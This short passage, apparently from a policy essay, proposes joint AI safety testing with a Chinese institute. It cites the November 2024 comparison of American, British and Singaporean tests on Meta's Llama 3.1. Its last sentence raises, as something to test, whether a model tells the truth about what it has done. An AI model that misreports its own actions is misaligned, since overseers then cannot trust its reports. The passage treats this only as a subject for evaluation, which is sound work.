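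Joint testing would give engineers practical work to do together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and compared results. No Chinese institute took part. Small differences in how each institute set up the tests could change the results, and knowledge of which differences matter is largely tacit. The exercise would suit a Chinese partner unusually well, because both sides could download the model and neither would have to give the other access to its laboratory. They could leave out weapons and cyberattacks and begin by testing whether a model tells the truth about what it has done.
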